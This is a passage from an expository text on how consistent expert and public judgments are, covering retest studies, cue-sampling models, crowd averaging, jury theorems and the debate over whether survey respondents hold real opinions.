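Decades of retests don't support a single figure for how consistent professionals are. Ashton (2000) reviewed experiments in which professionals judged realistic cases twice, mostly in medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, human resources, and business. Average reliability differed between these areas, and between experiments that repeated cases in the same session and those that waited days or months. The experiments varied so much in method and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

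In one of the larger retests since then, 102 US radiologists decided for each of 109 mammograms whether to recall the woman for more tests. Three to nine months later they judged a second set that included up to 58 of the same films, and nobody told them about the repeats. The typical radiologist changed 21% of their decisions on the repeated films, and the middle half changed between 14% and 28%.

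In Howard's study, the typical radiologist changed 9% of biopsy recommendations. The two figures needn't conflict, because recalling a woman for another look takes less suspicion than recommending a biopsy, and the films were different. The larger retest repeated only films from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years, so it can't be used to estimate how often radiologists would change their decision about a woman who did have cancer. The 102 participants were also volunteers from the 469 people the researchers invited.

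In the spine retest, 13 radiologists and chiropractors checked 300 X-rays for serious abnormalities twice, three months apart, and changed 13% of their answers. Only 50 of the X-rays showed a serious abnormality, so much of the agreement could have come from saying "normal" most of the time. If someone called one X-ray in six abnormal both times, chance agreement would be 72%, and 87% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.53. Typical accuracy also rose from 86% to 91% in the second round, so some of the changes were probably real improvements, and 13% probably overestimates the occasion noise.

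Fingerprint examiners decide whether a print from a crime scene and a print from a known person came from the same finger. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that the prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. When they changed a decision, they switched to "inconclusive" far more often than to the opposite conclusion, which the overall rate of change doesn't show.

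With 72 examiners, these are good estimates for the group, but 25 pairs are too few to assess one examiner. Someone whose true rate is 90% could easily score anywhere from 78% to 100%.

### Why some cases change more than others

The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed a model that helps explain which answers will change. As in Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers, a person draws a small sample of considerations and gives the answer most of them support. In Koriat's model, the considerations are pieces of evidence called cues, such as the shape of a shadow on a film.

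Suppose an expert samples n cues, where n is an odd number, and each cue independently points to the right answer with probability p. The probability that the expert answers correctly is the probability that more than half of the cues point the right way:

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cues out of n. If the expert has forgotten the case by the second reading, they draw a fresh sample. The probability that the two answers differ is then

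I = 2P(1 − P)

With five cues, the model gives these results:

| Chance that a cue points to the right answer, p | Chance of answering correctly, P | Chance of changing the answer, I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 11% |

Experts change their answers most when the cues are evenly balanced. When most of the cues point the wrong way, experts answer consistently but are usually wrong. A question that most judges get wrong is a misleading case, which the researchers call "wicked". Giving the same answer twice therefore shows that most of the cues favor that answer, but it may still be wrong.

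The model also covers confidence, which depends on how one-sided the sampled cues are. If s is the share of them that favour the chosen answer, then

confidence = 1 − √(s(1 − s))

Confidence is 1 when all five cues favor the same answer, 0.60 when four do, and 0.51 when three do. An expert will often be both confident and wrong on a misleading case.

Researchers tested four predictions of the model on the mammogram and spine X-ray readings. The first three held in both sets. Individuals changed their answers more often on cases where the experts had disagreed with one another, and they were less confident about those cases, even without knowing that others disagreed. They also more often changed answers they had been less sure of. The evidence on misleading cases was weaker for the spine X-rays, which had few such cases and only 13 readers.

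The fourth prediction was that, when an expert gave two different answers to the same case, choosing the more confident one would improve accuracy on ordinary cases and reduce it on misleading ones. This was only partly right, because choosing the more confident answer improved on the first answer in ordinary cases but made little difference in misleading ones. The spine readers were also more accurate the second time, which the model does not allow for.

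How often readers changed their answers depended much more on which mammogram or X-ray they were reading than on who was reading it. Giving extra attention to ambiguous cases would therefore probably improve consistency more than removing the least consistent readers. Researchers can find many of these cases without a retest by looking for ones where several experts disagree or are unsure.

This shortcut works less well for questions of value, because people have lasting differences. The model treats all experts as alike, so the chance that one expert changes an answer equals the chance that two experts disagree. In the kidney pair where participants split 53 to 47, identical people would have repeated their answers only about half the time, but participants repeated theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement came from people who consistently preferred different patients.

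### What else researchers have tested

In the kidney experiments, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, and used those weights to score each patient. On the contested pairs, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation is partly circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights. Someone who wavered between two patients would tend to end up with similar scores for them.

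A finer answer scale also produces more changes, because it records small movements that a coarser scale misses. Comparing different surveys is weak evidence of this, since their questions also differ. The moral dilemmas allow a better comparison, because the same ratings can be grouped in different ways. On the full seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed, compared with about 25% when they were grouped into "should", "neither" and "should not". The lower figure does not mean people were more consistent, and grouping loses information about how strongly they felt.

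Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people changed their answers because they had rushed. On the contested pair described above, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. Having more facts to weigh didn't explain the changes either. The patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five respects, as they did in every contested pair, yet stability on that easy pair was still 99%.

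In the moral dilemma study, 241 participants returned for a third round, which tested whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, such as further thought or a conversation with a friend. If so, most should have kept their new view. Instead, those who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

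The same researchers tested whether reflective or open-minded people change their answers more often. Three measures of these traits did not predict whether a rating would change. Two of them weakly predicted switching sides, but in opposite directions. The test was not strong, because the short questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking was unreliable.

Growing confidence didn't explain the changes either, since it should have made the second ratings more extreme. Among the ratings that changed without reaching or crossing the midpoint, only 45% moved towards the end of the scale. Many participants each changed their answers on a few dilemmas, so a few erratic people didn't cause most of the instability.

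## What averaging removes and what it leaves

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth could pay sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the roughly 800 tickets and reported that the guesses averaged 1,197 lb, against a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the 1 lb difference came from a copying error. The ox had weighed 1,197 lb, exactly the average of the 787 usable tickets.

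The individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of 62 lb. If the visitors had no shared bias and their errors were independent, the average of 787 guesses would typically miss by 62/√787, or about 2 lb. The average therefore needed some luck to be exactly right, but not to be close. It is harder to explain why the visitors had so little shared bias. Some were butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living, and Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, add that the sixpenny fee probably put off people who knew nothing about oxen.

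A much larger crowd did far worse. In 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain offered visitors a €100,000 prize for guessing how many small objects were in a transparent container. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed the guesses of more than 150,000 people in each year. The averages were between 346% and 911% too high, because a minority of enormous guesses pulled them up. Averaging on a logarithmic scale reduces their influence, but the results were still 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. With so many players, chance explains very little of these errors. Raising the 2015 result to allow for the two earlier underestimates would have made it worse, so the organisers could not have used past results to correct the errors.

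### The error of an average

Suppose n people each answer a question once. As before, each person's error is the sum of shared bias, personal bias and occasion noise, μ + u_i + v_i. The error of their average is

μ + (u_1 + … + u_n)/n + (v_1 + … + v_n)/n

The shared bias is the same for everyone, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The other two terms shrink because positive and negative values partly cancel. Let τ² be the variance of personal bias across the population, and σ² the variance of occasion noise. If the people are a random sample and their noise is independent, the sum of their personal biases has variance nτ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves τ²/n. The same steps give σ²/n for the noise. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

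E = μ² + (τ² + σ²)/n

For the casino guesses, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that τ² was about twice σ². The following table uses that ratio, with τ² = 2, σ² = 1 and μ² = 0.25.

| Number of people | Expected squared error | Share due to shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.253 | 99% |
| No limit | 0.25 | 100% |

Averaging the answers of the first ten people removes most of the error that averaging can remove. Adding ninety more reduces the squared error by only 0.27, and no crowd from this population can get below 0.25. Real data can follow this pattern closely enough for it to be useful. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* fits measured crowd errors with a curve of the same shape, a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the number of estimates.

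The usual margin of error covers only the error that shrinks as people are added. It leaves out shared bias, so it becomes more misleading as the group grows. With 100 people, the standard error of the average is √0.03, or about 0.17, so a 95% confidence interval extends 0.34 either side, which is less than the shared bias of 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval will contain the truth only about 18% of the time. With ten people, the average is less accurate, but the wider interval would contain the truth about 85% of the time.

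### Inconsistent people and consistent mistakes

If people contradict themselves because of independent occasion noise, averaging enough people's answers removes nearly all of its effect, so a group answer can be good even when self-agreement is poor. But high self-agreement doesn't guarantee a good group answer.

Imagine one population whose members are erratic but have little shared bias, and another whose members are steady but share a larger one.

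| | Erratic population | Steady population |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias squared, μ² | 0.04 | 1 |
| Personal bias plus noise, τ² + σ² | 4 | 0.5 |
| Expected squared error, 1 person | 4.04 | 1.50 |
| Expected squared error, 4 people | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Expected squared error, 100 people | 0.08 | 1.01 |

The steady population is the better choice for someone who needs a single adviser, but the erratic one is better for someone who can ask four or more people, even though it would look much worse on a retest.

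Retesting the group doesn't reveal the shared bias either. In the example with μ² = 0.25, if the same 100 people answered again, the two averages would typically differ by √(2σ²/100), or 0.14. The average from a new sample of 100 people would typically differ from the first average by √(2(τ² + σ²)/100), or 0.24. Neither difference depends on μ, so the group's average could change by only 0.14 on a retest and still be 0.5 away from the truth.

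For the same reason, a noise audit cannot detect the shared bias. In such an audit, several judges assess the same cases separately so that managers can see how much they disagree. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of panels and selection procedures, adds that two panels with the same bias will agree more because of it. Arbuzov recommends testing judges on cases with known answers and repeating some of the cases to separate noise from bias.

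An influence, such as the order of survey questions, averages out only if it varies from person to person. A survey completed in one afternoon may therefore have a shared error, such as the effect of that day's news, that would average out if the interviews were spread over a month.

### The effective number of judges

On a single question, μ is a fixed number, but it varies across questions. For example, people may all overestimate the weight of a bulky suitcase and all underestimate the weight of a small one packed with books. When one judge guesses too high, others are likely to as well, so the judges' errors are correlated across questions even if the judges have never met.

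Let s² be the variance of one judge's errors across questions, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors. To keep the formula simple, assume that errors average zero over the whole set of questions, and that every judge has the same s² and every pair the same ρ. The expected squared error of an average of n judges is then

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With k fully independent judges, it would be s²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

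k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the effective number of judges is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

| Correlation between errors, ρ | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
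| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This is the earlier error formula in another form. If μ² averages 0.25 across questions and τ² + σ² = 3, then s² is 3.25 and ρ is 0.25/3.25, or 0.077. One hundred judges are then equivalent to 11.6 independent ones, and the squared error is 3.25/11.6, or 0.28, as in the earlier formula.

Even a small correlation between judges, such as 0.1, means that adding 900 judges to an existing 100 barely improves the average. Halving the correlation to 0.05 helps much more, making the original 100 judges equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Choosing judges with different training or sources of information can reduce the correlation, but Arbuzov warns that this helps only if the new judges are not much more biased than the old ones.

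Arbuzov also shows that averaging can make a panel's scores far more repeatable than one judge's but leave them nearly as biased. In the model, twelve judges with similar training have biases correlated at 0.9, while their occasion noise is independent. Averaging reduces the noise to 29% of one judge's, but it reduces the varying part of their bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

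Judges who are kept apart can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that separation makes their errors independent. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still have heard the same misleading witness, learned the same way of thinking about the problem, or sat in the same hot room. Conversation can add to the correlation, though it can also spread good information.

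### The Spearman–Brown formula

The effective number of judges depends on the correlations between their errors, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers. Correlations between the judges' scores are much easier to obtain, and the Spearman–Brown formula uses them to predict how repeatable a panel's average will be.

Suppose several judges score the same set of essays. Let R be the reliability of a single judge, meaning the correlation we would expect between the scores of two judges. If each judge's score has a variance of 1, then R of this variance comes from differences between essays that the judges perceive in common, and 1 − R comes from personal reactions and noise. Averaging n judges leaves the common part alone and divides the rest by n. The reliability of the average is the common part's share of what remains:

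R_n = R / (R + (1 − R)/n) = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

With a single-judge reliability of 0.4 and six judges, this gives 2.4/3 = 0.8. If another six judges from the same population scored the essays, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.8. The earlier figure of 0.90 for an average of nine personality items was calculated the same way.

The formula predicts repeatability, not truth, because the common part includes any mistakes the judges share. For example, the 0.4 might consist of 0.3 from the essays' real quality and 0.1 from a preference for long essays, even though length is unrelated to quality.

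| Number of judges | Reliability of the average | Correlation of the average with real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Adding judges, up to about six, makes the average both more repeatable and more accurate. Beyond that, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with quality levels off at 0.87. Reporting only the reliability of 0.99 would not show that length was affecting the scores.

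To predict how well two different panels would agree, R must measure agreement between judges. If R is instead one person's correlation with their own earlier scores, that person's bias counts as part of the common signal, and R predicts only how repeatable their own average would be.

Arbuzov compares such predictions with results from peer review. An analysis of many studies put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.34. From that figure, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.61 to 0.67 for panels of three or four. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59. The prediction was slightly too high, perhaps because the 0.34 came from journals, which have different reviewers and a different range of papers. Even with these correlations, one committee rejected about half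 of the papers that the other accepted.

### Majority votes and misleading cases

Groups usually settle questions with two possible answers by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about such votes, his jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that one of the two answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability of choosing it, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with each larger odd number of voters (1, 3, 5 and so on) and approaches 1 as the group grows.

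Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members shows why. They can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both of them vote against it. Suppose each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, and the existing votes are evenly split except for one deciding voter. The chance that this voter is wrong and both newcomers are right is 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. The chance that this voter is right and both newcomers are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. The newcomers are therefore more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. If p is 0.4, the two probabilities swap, and the newcomers are more likely to cause a mistake.

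The chance of a correct majority comes from the same binomial formula as in Koriat's model of experts, with voters in place of cues:

| Number of voters | Majority is right, p = 0.6 | Majority is right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting amplifies whichever way people lean, so on misleading questions it turns a modest tendency to err into near-certain error. A retest can't show whether people lean toward the right answer or the wrong one. Someone who is right with probability 0.6 gives the same answer twice 52% of the time, and so does someone who is right with probability 0.4. That is close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, yet a majority vote of 101 people is almost always right if each is right with probability 0.6, and almost always wrong if the probability is 0.4.

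Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a similar theorem for numerical answers, using the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. They assume that each person has a better-than-even chance of not overestimating and the same for not underestimating. Both can be true only if the middle of the distribution of possible answers is exactly the truth. For the median, that amounts to assuming no shared bias. Dietrich and List describe the theorem's assumptions as very unrealistic.

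Condorcet's theorem has a related difficulty. It assumes that voters' errors are independent and that each voter is right more often than wrong. If voters have all seen the same misleading evidence, their errors are correlated, so the first assumption fails. Considering only cases with that evidence can restore independence, but in those cases voters are probably wrong more often than right, which violates the second assumption. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single way of defining the probabilities justifies both assumptions.

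It is more realistic to assume that p varies from question to question. If p is 0.6 on 80% of questions and 0.4 on the other 20%, one person is right 56% of the time overall. Condorcet's formula, applied to that average, predicts that a majority of 101 people will be right 89% of the time, but the true figure is 79%. Larger groups still help, but their accuracy can't exceed 80%, the share of questions on which each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

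Larger groups are sometimes less accurate. If p, the chance that one person answers correctly, is 0.95 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the other 30%, one person is right 78.5% of the time, a majority of eleven 77.4%, and a majority of 101 only 70.6%. Voting adds little on the easy questions, where one person is already nearly always right, but makes errors much more likely on the misleading ones. So an average p well above one half doesn't show that a bigger vote is better.

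The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sufficient condition, provided the errors are independent once shared causes are taken into account. For any given margin, p must exceed one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by it. The mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 meets this condition because 0.6 is more common. The mixture of 0.95 and 0.4 does not, because p is never 0.6 to balance the cases at 0.4. Dietrich and List show that, under the same condition, the median also becomes more reliable as the group grows, but its reliability stays below 1 if some situations are misleading.

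### The diversity prediction theorem

People often justify diverse groups by citing the diversity prediction theorem, which relates a group's error to the spread of its members' answers:

(group average − truth)² = average of (answer − truth)² − average of (answer − group average)²

The group's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the variance of the answers, which is called the diversity. When Ana, Ben and Cara first guessed the weight of the 20 kg suitcase, they said 26, 20 and 20 kg. Their squared errors average (36 + 0 + 0)/3 = 12. Their guesses average 22 kg, with a variance of (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8. The group's squared error is therefore 12 − 8 = 4, which matches the square of its 2 kg error.

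*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a short proof of the theorem. Each person's error equals the group's error plus the difference between that person's answer and the group average. Squaring both sides and averaging over people shows that the average squared error equals the group's squared error, plus the variance of the answers, plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because differences from an average sum to zero. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem, which states that the group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) describes the theorem as equivalent to the definition of sample variance.

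The theorem is therefore an identity, true of any list of numbers and any target, even if the answers are random or everyone is badly wrong. No experiment could contradict it, so its truth is not evidence that diversity helps. Changing the diversity of the answers usually changes their individual accuracy too, so more diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error. If Ana had guessed 38 kg instead of 26, the variance would have risen from 8 to 72, but the average squared error would have risen more, from 12 to 108, and the group's squared error would have gone from 4 to 36.

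The identity supports the narrower claim that if the members of two groups are equally accurate on average, the group whose answers vary more has the more accurate average answer. A recruiter applying this would need to find people who think differently and are just as accurate.

A wide spread of answers often means the question is hard. Reia and Fontanari studied a long-running survey in which economists forecast US economic indicators. When the economists disagreed more about the size of the economy, their average forecast tended to have a larger error. The correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. This doesn't show that disagreement caused the errors, since an uncertain economy could produce both.

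The theorem guarantees only that the group's squared error won't exceed the average squared error of its members. A few terrible answers can raise that average so much that most members still beat the group. In one of the surveys, four forecasts were so far off that about 85% of the 39 economists were closer to the truth than the average forecast.

Across 8,650 sets of economists' forecasts, the average forecast was more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in 67% of cases, and more accurate than all of them in only 2%. Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who were unbiased and independent, but whose forecasts had the same spread as the economists'. The average was more accurate than most of the simulated forecasts in 99.8% of cases. The difference is probably due to errors the economists shared, such as when hardly any of them expected a recession.

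Reia and Fontanari conclude that this modest advantage doesn't justify the fame of crowd wisdom. But they count one question at a time, which understates the value of a group. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to nearly 2,000 people, and took either the median or the most popular answer as the group's. On a single question, the group did better than about 65% of individuals on average. Over the 20 questions on a topic, it did better than about 85%, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly while the group rarely did. It is also hard to know in advance which individuals will beat the group. The researchers had left out questions that were obvious or impossible, so the group's advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

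## Whether there is a settled answer to find

Averaging a person's answers always produces a number, even if the person has no opinion and answers by tossing a coin. On a question with two options, a coin-tosser's answers average out to an even split in the long run and scatter around it as occasion noise should. Questions of policy or morality often have no true answer to check against, so a researcher has to work out whether people's answers vary around a view they hold or whether they hold none. Political scientists have argued about this for more than sixty years, at first over a single set of interviews from the 1950s.

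### Converse's settled and random answerers

The political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable than any of the policy opinions. Converse had no repeat interviews with members of Congress, but guessed that about 18 in 20 of them would have kept to the same side.

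People's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their answers from 1958 did. Real changes of mind add up over time, so if they explained the differences, the 1956 answers would have predicted less well.

Converse explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a view that never changes and everyone else picks a side at random each time. Suppose 30 people in 100 have a settled view, half on each side, and the other 70 answer at random. About 35 of those 70 will repeat their first answer by chance, so about 65 people in 100, or 13 in 20, will give the same answer twice.

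The model also predicts what happens in the third interview. The 35 people who switched must all be coin-tossers, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. Of the 65 who didn't switch, 30 are settled, so their correlation should be 30/65, or 0.46. Converse did the same kind of calculation for a question on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The model predicted correlations of 0 and 0.47, and the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse put down to a small group who really had changed their minds. He concluded that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on the private business question.

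This close fit is good evidence that hardly anyone was changing their mind, but it doesn't show that anyone lacked an opinion. Suppose instead that all 100 people have a view, half on each side, and that each gives the answer matching it 77% of the time. They will also repeat themselves 65% of the time. Among those who switch, the third answer is again unpredictable, because someone who has given each answer once has revealed nothing about which way they lean. Among the rest, the correlation is again 0.46. The two accounts come apart only when people answer more than three times:

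| Answers from each person | Same answer every time: 30% settled, 70% tossing coins | Same answer every time: everyone leaning 77 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 39% | 36% |
| 10 | 30% | 8% |

A later test has the same weakness. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, checked whether people's answers on power and housing went with their answers to other domestic questions. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, the average association was 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958 among people who kept to one side, and 0.09 and 0.13 among people who switched. This fits Converse's account, but switchers would also show almost no association if they all had a view and expressed it unreliably.

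Longer series of answers are more informative. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, cite models that Hill and Kriesi fitted to four waves of interviews. The models favoured Converse's and Zaller's accounts over the explanation that noisy questions make answers vary. In the kidney experiments, participants' answers to the contested pairs varied from nearly random to perfectly steady, a range that neither of the two simple models in the table predicts.

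### Noisy questions and steady opinions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the questions were vague, so people with steady opinions had trouble matching their views to the answers on offer. After he corrected for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

The three-wave method described earlier shows why a correction can have such a large effect. Suppose the correlation between every pair of interviews is 0.3, as it would be in both columns of the table above. The estimated reliability is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 0.3. Dividing each observed correlation by 0.3 gives 1, which means that people's underlying positions never moved and that 70% of the variation in their answers was error. Converse would have concluded from the same three correlations that 30% of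 people had firm opinions and 70% had none.

The correction therefore can't settle the dispute, because it counts all short-lived variation as error, whatever its cause. Zaller and Feldman complain that "measurement error" in this sense is little more than another name for unexplained variation. Converse made the related objection that a question can't be solely at fault if one group answers it with perfect consistency and another answers at random.

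Achen's better evidence came from comparing groups. If answers changed because people had no opinion, those who follow politics closely should give steadier answers than those who don't, but he found very little difference. Smith found the same when he reanalysed those interviews. But Converse had found that when people brought up an issue without prompting, their answers on it were almost as stable as party loyalty. General interest in politics may be the wrong thing to measure, since someone who cares deeply about school desegregation may never have thought about foreign aid.

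Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) tried to remove the noise by averaging each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject. According to Freeder and colleagues, these averages were much more stable than single answers, and scales of about 25 questions were as stable as party loyalty. The correlation between interviews was only about 0.15 higher for people who knew a lot about politics than for people who knew little. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder concluded that most people have stable opinions, at least on broad areas of policy.

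Freeder and colleagues repeated the exercise with 475 Americans who had answered four questions on economic policy in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between the two years was 0.43 for a single question and 0.61 for the average of all four. But averaging reduces random variation from any source, including a person's own wavering, so the rise doesn't show that the questions were to blame. They then grouped people by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each issue:

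| Issues on which the person placed the candidates correctly | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.88 |

Everyone answered the same four questions, and the researchers averaged the answers in the same way, so vague wording can't easily explain the wide gap. General political knowledge made much less difference. The correlation was 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable, which may be why earlier comparisons found so little difference. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

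Their result doesn't show that knowledge makes opinions stable. People who care about an issue may learn where the candidates stand, and people who know their party's position may just repeat it each time they are asked. Those repeated answers are steady, and a poll can measure them well, but they would change if the party changed its position.

A researcher can therefore average someone's answers to related questions to reliably place them on economic policy as a whole. The person may still have no settled view on health insurance, just as someone with a stable personality score may change their answers to individual items.

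### Randomness in the person

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. In 53 online surveys, they asked a two-answer question twice in the same session, with other questions in between, and on average 23.0% of people changed their answer. Correcting known faults in the wording of four questions did not clearly change how often people switched. Neither did asking the same leading question before both attempts, which should have brought similar thoughts to mind each time. This second result counts against Zaller and Feldman's account, though one leading question controls only some of what a person thinks about.

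Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in people themselves. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for A or B for each of four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, 75%. Someone who picks A three times in four is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Yet 45% of respondents did not choose A every time. Someone can know which option is better and still answer inconsistently, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the person has no preference.

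But Jenke and King's average doesn't rule out the possibility that some people have no opinion. If 54% of people had settled answers and 46% picked one of two answers at random, 23% would change their answers when asked again. About the same share would change if everyone had an 87% chance of giving one answer and a 13% chance of giving the other. Jenke and King's main argument that people do have opinions is that decades of research have found real preferences on many subjects. That research shows that many people have preferences, but a large minority could still have none on a given question. Most of Jenke and King's own questions also asked people to choose between two described options, often candidates, which may be easier than forming a view on an abstract policy.

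### Answers that depend on how one asks

When interviewers in Zaller and Feldman's survey asked people to stop and think before answering, about three quarters voiced some conflict or ambivalence on each of three policy issues. On Zaller and Feldman's account, such a person has an average answer, but it is an average over the thoughts that a particular interview tends to bring to mind, so it may differ in another interview.

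Question order can also change the majority answer in a group. In the experiment on communist reporters, support was 37% with one order and 73% with the other. A survey that used each order for half of its respondents would report 55% support. If only one respondent in five got the order that raised support, it would report 44%. A large enough sample would make either figure precise, but the researcher's choice of how many respondents got each order would still decide whether the survey found a majority in favour.

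Zaller developed these ideas in a 1992 book, which explained the positions on issues that people pick up from political leaders. He later wrote that the book had overstated the importance of these positions. He thought the core of the model was still sound, but that the book had neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape, including some that people may not be able to put into words when an interviewer asks. A person may therefore give unstable answers to a policy question while holding a firm view about something the question doesn't capture.

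Psychologists reached a similar position from studies of choice. Paul Slovic (1995) argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant. The best evidence is the preference reversal, which Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People choose one option over another, but put a higher value on the one they rejected. For example, someone may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet ask for more money to give up the large one. The person may have thought carefully about both answers, and may give the same two again a week later.

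Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found the same pattern in moral judgements, in six studies with 719 people. They compared two acts:

- killing one person directly to save many others
- killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few others

People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated each act on its own, but judged the indirect killing to be worse when they rated the two side by side. The reversal appeared whether the two tasks were done by different people or the same people. A likely reason is that the number of lives saved means little to people without another number to compare it with, while the directness of a killing is striking by itself.

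Landy and colleagues also tested a task called matching, in which people adjust one feature of an option until the two options seem equally good. People's answers favoured the direct killing more often in this task than when they simply chose between the options or rated them. People who trusted their intuitions more were more prone to these reversals.

Each method gives a consistent ranking, but the two rankings disagree, so neither noise nor a small sample can explain such results. Adding people would only make the contradiction clearer. The answers alone can't show which method is fairer, though one could argue that the side-by-side ratings are better informed because people could see what was at stake in both cases. *Is Popular Rule Possible?*, an essay published by Brookings, goes further and argues that citizens have attitudes but not preferences, because their values and beliefs aren't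 complete or coherent enough to form a public will. The reversals support this for close or unfamiliar questions, but not for questions that people answer the same way however they are asked.

### When random answers cancel

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro were more hopeful. In *The Rational Public* (1992), they argued that even if many individuals answer at random, their errors cancel out in a large population, so public opinion as a whole can be stable and sensible. Converse had already conceded that many of the public's scattered concerns cancel out.

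The argument is partly right. Suppose that 30% of people have a settled view and 80% of them favour a proposal, while everyone else tosses a coin. Support in the whole population is

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

The majority in the poll is on the same side as most people with opinions, but it looks much narrower. Random answers favour neither side, but they still count towards the total and pull it towards 50%. Changes in opinion look smaller for the same reason. If support among people with settled opinions rose from 50% to 80%, a poll of everyone would move only from 50% to 59%.

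Stable results from one poll to the next are weak evidence that people hold real opinions. If the same 1,000 people answered a question twice, and 700 of them chose their answers by tossing a coin each time, the overall result would typically move by only about 2 percentage points.

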